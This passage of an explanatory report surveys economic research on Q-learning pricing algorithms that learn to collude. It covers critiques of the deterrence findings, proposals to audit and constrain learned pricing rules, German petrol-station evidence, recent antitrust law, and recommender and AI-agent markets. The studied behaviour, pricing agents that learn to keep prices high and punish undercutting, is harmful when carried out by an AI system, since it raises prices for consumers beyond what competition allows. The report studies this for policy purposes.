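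To test this, the group ran both methods in the critics' market, where the two products are identical, cost 1 to make and sell for at most 2. Without memory, the algorithms that explored at random almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those with optimistic initialisation settled far higher. With a one-period memory, random exploration led to competitive prices when δ was low and to more than 80 per cent of monopoly profit when δ was high enough. Optimistic initialisation led to high prices even with δ close to zero. Forced price cuts triggered punishment only where it could make a difference to the algorithms.

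This answers the specific charge well, because a general failure to learn should also have kept prices high among short-sighted algorithms. It also means the result depends on a technical choice about exploration, and little is known about which method firms use.

### Do the algorithms really deter price cuts?

The most serious challenge to the group's interpretation came in October 2026. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning algorithms in the group's original market and reproduced its main findings. Prices were about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and a forced one-period price cut was not profitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

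They then forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price, much as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already found this reaction, and Calvano and his co-authors acknowledged in 2023 that it was puzzling. They noted that some textbook collusive strategies also punish price rises, but it was unclear why algorithms would learn to do so by trial and error.

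Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offered a simpler explanation. In 914 pairs, the two strategies led back to the same prices from all 225 possible situations, so high prices would return after any disturbance. In 2020, the group had found almost the same thing in 92 per cent of sessions, but had interpreted it as an ability to restart cooperation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's more damaging result concerns a firm that plans a whole series of prices around its rival's reactions, rather than cutting its price for one period. They held each partner's strategy fixed and calculated the best possible plan against it, which increased discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Both algorithms were already playing a best response in only one pair, whereas the group had reported this for about half of pairs.

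Part of the gap may come from training, since most of these pairs trained for a fixed two million periods. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs with the group's own stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4 per cent, but five pairs are too few for a precise figure. The two researchers attributed most of the difference to the test itself. They understood the 2020 article to mean that the group checked whether an algorithm could gain by changing one price and then returning to its learned strategy. The article describes solving a system of linear equations, which fits that reading because finding the best plan over all future prices is not a linear problem.

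If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, the 2020 experiment showed that the algorithms deter simple price cuts, but not that they deter a competitor able to plan ahead. That would undermine the group's claim that there is very little scope for exploiting the trained algorithms, "no matter how smart the opponent is". Such a competitor might not keep the full gain for long, since an opposing algorithm that was still learning would adapt. The high prices are not in dispute, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that they last because neither algorithm ever tries the profitable deviations once exploration has faded.

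## What has Pastorello's group proposed to do about algorithmic collusion, and what has it studied since?

Economists still disagree about why the algorithms' prices stay high. But if such prices appeared in a real market, competition authorities would have little power to act, because the firms would not have agreed to anything. Pastorello's only known statements on this problem are in joint papers, so they represent the group's views.

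### From a possible risk to a proposal

The group's position became firmer between 2019 and the end of 2020. In *Algorithmic Pricing* (2019), a survey of the law, economics and computer science, Denicolò, Calzolari and colleagues wrote that if algorithms sustain collusion better than people do, authorities may have to reconsider their traditional tools. In a July 2020 article for a competition-law magazine, Calvano and colleagues called algorithmic collusion a real risk but thought its seriousness was still difficult to assess.

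Pastorello's group distinguished algorithmic collusion from older problems that involve software. Managers who have already fixed prices may use algorithms to carry out the deal. Competitors may hand their pricing to the same software company, which then coordinates them, or they may program their algorithms to cooperate. People still decide the strategy in all these cases, and the group saw no new difficulty for the law.

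Collusion that algorithms learn by themselves is closer to tacit collusion between people. Authorities mostly tolerate tacit collusion because they think it is rare and hard to detect or remedy. Calvano and colleagues argued that all these reasons are weaker for algorithms. An agency can demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated market, which it cannot do with a manager. It can also tell the firm to stop using that algorithm, whereas people cannot forget how to collude.

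They also returned to the idea that algorithms may be better than people at colluding, this time by analogy with chess and Go, where learning algorithms far outperform humans. The analogy is weak because in those games one player's gain is the other's loss, so skill at them is little evidence of whether two algorithms can learn to cooperate. The group ended the article by saying it was still difficult to tell whether policy should change.

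Four months later, they proposed a change in a *Science* paper with a new co-author, Joseph Harrington. He had already suggested in 2018 that the law should target the pricing rules that algorithms learn.

### Testing an algorithm's pricing rule

In *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) first described how people collude: managers communicate, adopt a pricing rule, and charge higher prices. Courts rarely accept the higher prices as proof of collusion, because outsiders cannot precisely measure the costs and demand that determine the competitive price. The rule, such as a threat to answer any price cut with a price war, exists only in the managers' heads. If the threat works, nobody undercuts, so the price war never happens.

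Courts have therefore relied on evidence of communication. The chief executives of the auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's planned their collusion in a limousine at Kennedy airport, and the FBI secretly taped the makers of lysine, an animal feed additive, in a hotel in Maui. United States law requires evidence that one firm invited a competitor to collude and that the competitor accepted.

Pastorello's group proposed that authorities dealing with algorithms look for collusive pricing rules instead of communication. Algorithms that teach themselves to collude leave no evidence of communication, and even if courts accepted another kind of evidence, they would have to decide whether two programs can have the "meeting of minds" that the law requires. But an investigator can put an algorithm in a simulated market, force a price cut and observe the response while costs and demand stay fixed,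 as the group did in its own experiments.

To make this practical, Calvano and colleagues set out a research programme in three steps:

1. Produce collusion in realistic simulated markets, where the researchers know the competitive price and can tell when prices exceed it.
2. Audit the algorithms to find the pricing rules that support the high prices.
3. Constrain the learning so that algorithms do not acquire those rules, much as computer scientists try to prevent racial and gender bias.

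For the audit, they suggested looking for price wars after a price cut, firms that match each other's price changes, and stronger reactions to a rival's price cuts than to its price rises. They also recognised that algorithms might collude in ways no economist had imagined, and suggested giving an algorithm a second module that explains its strategy in words.

Later experiments suggest that the audit would be harder to carry out. In simulations, algorithms also cut their prices when a rival raised its own, which makes their reactions to price cuts and price rises harder to tell apart. The most recent critics found that a competitor that plans ahead can profitably undercut these algorithms. If they are right, a price war after one forced cut does not prove that the threat of punishment keeps prices high.

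The economists saw two legal options. One is to make certain pricing algorithms unlawful, perhaps under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition. They cited as precedent the 2017 case of Michael Coscia, a trader who used software to place large orders and cancel them before they were filled. The comparison is imperfect because Coscia had commissioned the software for that purpose, whereas self-taught algorithms learn to collude without being designed to. The other is to hold firms responsible for whatever pricing rules their algorithms learn, which would give firms a reason to check those rules.

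They acknowledged that nobody had yet turned the idea of a collusive rule into a workable legal test, that algorithms are hard to interpret, and that courts may be unwilling or unable to handle such technical evidence. They also said regulators would have to preserve the benefits of pricing algorithms, such as quicker responses to market changes.

### Monitoring or approval?

Two of Pastorello's co-authors have described different ways of supervising algorithms. Calvano told Planet Money in 2019 that there were three schools of thought. Some people would leave pricing to the market and expect buyers to get their own algorithms. Others would create an agency to test algorithms before firms could use them, as the American drug regulator does with medicines. He said the group would instead let firms deploy the algorithms "because they can do a lot of good", while antitrust authorities monitored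 them and intervened against anti-competitive uses.

Calzolari sounded closer to the drug-regulator model in *Protecting consumers from higher prices due to AI* (2020), a European University Institute news item about the *Science* article. Calzolari compared the group's idea with clinical trials and said that self-learning algorithms would need testing before release. The institute added that algorithms tending towards collusion would be blacklisted. Neither statement is evidence of Pastorello's opinion, and the *Science* article leaves room for both approaches.

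Approval before release is less reliable when algorithms keep learning afterwards. In the group's experiments, collusion mostly broke down when trained algorithms were paired with new partners, then returned with further training. A single test before release could easily miss collusion that returns later.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

The group's main evidence from a real market came from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), which studied petrol stations in Germany. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, and a government agency collects detailed price data. Stations do not disclose whether they use such software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

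In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) described the method used in the final version. The researchers tracked how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to crude oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

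A station might buy the software because its local market was already changing, which would make the software look responsible for effects it did not cause. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as an instrument, meaning something that affects a station's decision to adopt but should not otherwise affect its margins. For example, a brand's headquarters may help pay for the software, which has little to do with competition on a particular street.

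In the 2020 version, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose by 9 per cent at stations with local competitors that adopted algorithmic pricing. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted it, but did not change if only one did. In *Science*, Pastorello's group cited an increase of 20 to 30 per cent. These percentages apply to the margin, not the pump price, so if a station earns 10 cents a litre, a 28 per cent increase adds less than 3 cents.

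The final version has the same pattern, but accounts of the size of the margin increase vary. In the published abstract, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) reported that margins in markets with two or three stations increase only if all the stations adopt, but they gave no percentage. Clark and Ershov, two of the four researchers, put the increase in those markets at almost 40 per cent and the average effect of adoption at about 15 per cent. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave 30 per cent for the small markets in material for a talk by Ershov.

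The pattern of results is more informative than any of these figures, and is good evidence that the software weakened competition. If the software only predicted demand better, it should also have raised margins at stations without competitors, but it had much less effect there. Where all stations had adopted it, they became more likely to respond at once to a competitor's price cut, but not to a price rise. This does not establish that algorithms taught themselves to collude, because the researchers could not see which software each station used. If competitors had bought the same product, its supplier could have coordinated their prices. Clark and Ershov recommended that authorities carry out a census of petrol-pricing software to find out.

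### The case against new rules

In July 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported that there had been few antitrust cases about pricing algorithms and that most concerned agreements made in traditional ways. Yet automated pricing was already common in 2015, when more than a third of sellers in a sample of Amazon's best-selling products used it. Critics concluded that authorities could manage with their existing tools. The small number of cases is weak evidence for that, however, because the group's complaint is that the law cannot reach self-taught collusion even when someone finds it.

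It would also be hard to write a rule against retaliation that doesn't discourage competition. A firm that cuts its price after a rival does is usually competing, but if it could be prosecuted for retaliation, its safest choice might be to keep its price high. The group's answer is that prices return to their old level after a collusive price war, but they also do so after an ordinary sale. A court would need a reliable way to tell the two apart, and nobody has one yet.

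*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants could hand all their pricing decisions to an algorithm, and a substantial number did. This weakens another objection, that simulations exaggerate the danger of collusion because managers may distrust algorithms and refuse to use them.

There is a good case against banning particular pricing rules now, but a much weaker one against giving authorities the power to examine firms' algorithms, because that would help show how common the problem is.

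In late 2026, American and European law mainly reaches firms that share software or have some arrangement with each other. The US Justice Department applies long-standing principles of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, to pricing algorithms, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). It has reached proposed settlements with landlords in its case against RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software. In July a federal appeals court ruled that guests of Atlantic City casino hotels had a plausible price-fixing claim. The guests alleged that the hotels fed private data into the same program and followed its suggested prices up to 90 per cent of the time, the Taipei journalist 何 (2026) reported in *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*. California's law, in force since January 2026, bans using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, but such conspiracies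 were already illegal, as the law firm Davis Polk (2025) noted. New York has banned pricing algorithms for setting residential rents, according to JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting*. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and concerted practices between firms, and Article 102 covers abuse of a dominant position. Under European Commission guidelines of September 2026, shared algorithms can support a finding that firms are dominant together, according to The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an article by AI-assisted staff. Those guidelines concern the exclusion of rivals, so they do not make high prices illegal in themselves. None of these measures clearly covers separate algorithms that learn to collude on their own.

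### Do recommendations help consumers?

Starting in 2023, the group also published research on recommender systems, software that predicts which products a user will like and shows those first. These systems can help people find better products, but they also change what sellers can charge. The group again tested algorithms in simulated markets.

The systems in these experiments use collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's tastes from other people's ratings. Suppose a travel guide scores 4 for its coverage of adventure and 1 for its coverage of food. A reader who gives adventure a weight of 0.9 and food a weight of 0.2 would rate it 0.9 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. The weights and scores are latent variables, so the system chooses values for them that reproduce the known ratings as closely as possible, then uses those values to predict the missing ratings.

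Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithmic Recommendation and Competition*, ran simulations with 24,000 users and 800 products. The recommendation system had only about 1.2 per cent of all possible ratings, or fewer than ten per user, so its predictions were imperfect, as they are in real markets.

The comparison was with consumers who search for themselves. They inspect products in random order, pay a small cost each time, and stop when the expected gain from another inspection no longer exceeds that cost. If products' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the best one so far is worth u, the expected gain is (1 − u)²/2. With a search cost of 0.02, a consumer should stop at the first product worth at least 0.8, which takes five inspections on average. With a recommender system, each consumer sees one recommended product first and either buys it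 or starts searching.

Recommendations made the markets much more concentrated. Calzolari and colleagues found that the sum of squared market shares doubled in one type of market and more than tripled in another. Products with broad appeal gained market share, while niche products lost it. Training the algorithm on choices it had already influenced made little further difference, so the group attributed most of the effect to the algorithm's prediction errors.

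When prices could not change, as on a subscription service, better matches and less searching still raised consumers' surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, by 1.2 to 5.8 per cent. But when sellers could adjust their prices, average prices rose by 7 to 15 per cent. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put the maximum increase at 16 per cent in a 2024 review article, *Artificial intelligence recommendations*.

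Prices rise because a recommended product reaches people who particularly like it. If a seller has no costs and its potential buyers value the product at anything from 0 to 10 euros, evenly spread, the most profitable price is 5 euros, and half of them buy. If the system sends only people who value it at 7 to 10 euros, the best price is 7 euros, because all of them will still buy.

The group has described the net effect on consumers differently at different times. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues concluded in a 2023 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Recommendations, and Competition*, that consumers probably gain overall for reasonable parameter values. Calvano (2026) repeated this in the abstract of a June seminar, *AI, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition*. But two months earlier, in *AI and Competition in Agentic Markets*, Calzolari (2026) had told a conference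 that the price rises outweigh the benefits. The 2025 results help explain how both can be true in different markets. Higher prices used up most of the gain from better matches, and could leave consumers worse off where products differed mainly in style rather than quality. The evidence best supports a small net gain, but the effect depends on the market.

The effect on consumers also depends on how much data the system has. Calvano and colleagues found that more data helps consumers at first by improving the matches, but that beyond some point higher prices outweigh this benefit. This gives an economic argument for some limits on data, separate from privacy concerns.

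However, the group found in a related study that forcing a platform to recommend the same products to everybody lowered prices but matched consumers with products so poorly that they lost overall. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling. The study's result is evidence against banning personalisation, but not against giving users that choice.

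The group also examined platforms that push a favoured product on people who would prefer another. The favoured seller then faces more buyers who are less keen on its product, so it cuts its price, and its competitors follow. Consumers still lose because they are matched with products that suit them less well, but the main danger is that competitors cannot survive. Calzolari and colleagues found that a platform would maximise its profit by misdirecting at most 32 per cent of users, since misdirecting more would cause too much price competition.

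In the main simulations, the system ignored prices when choosing what to recommend. A platform that favoured cheaper products might keep prices down, so these figures are not forecasts for real platforms. Pires et al. (2025) cited the work in *Recommender systems and competitive harm*, a brief on the Norwegian competition authority's website, when describing how recommender systems shape consumer choice and demand.

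### Markets of AI agents

Pastorello, Calvano, Calzolari and Denicolò are also working on a project about markets in which AI agents act for buyers as well as sellers, but they do not appear to have released a paper from it. Calzolari presented results on the subject in April 2026 but did not name co-authors, so it is unclear how much of what he presented comes from the joint project.

Calzolari put one AI buyer in a market with two Q-learning sellers of the kind the group had studied in 2020. The buyer's demand for product i is

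qᵢ = A − Bpᵢ + Cpⱼ,

where pᵢ is its price and pⱼ is the price of the other product. The buyer can act as if A, B and C were different from their true values. This is risky because it may end up buying quantities it does not really want.

The buyer learned to overstate A and B. Suppose the true values are 10, 2 and 1, and both prices are 4. The buyer wants 6 units of each product, and a seller that cuts its price to 3 sells 8. If the buyer acts as if A were 12 and B were 2.5, it still buys 6 units of each when both prices are 4, but a seller that cuts to 3 now sells 8.5. Undercutting becomes more tempting, so the sellers can sustain collusion only at lower prices.

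Total welfare was 10.8 per cent higher than with a buyer that always revealed its true demand. The buyer received most of the gain, but the sellers' profits did not fall. In a separate simulation with one AI buyer and one AI seller, trade was very often fully efficient.

These results give some support to the free-market view that buyers' algorithms will offset sellers' algorithms. But the simulated buyer makes up the whole market, so its choices directly affect the sellers' profits. One household's shopping agent would have much less influence unless sellers set a separate price for each customer, which Calzolari expects to become more common. Calzolari also assumed that the agent knows its owner's preferences perfectly, and listed conveying those preferences to the agent as a problem for future research.
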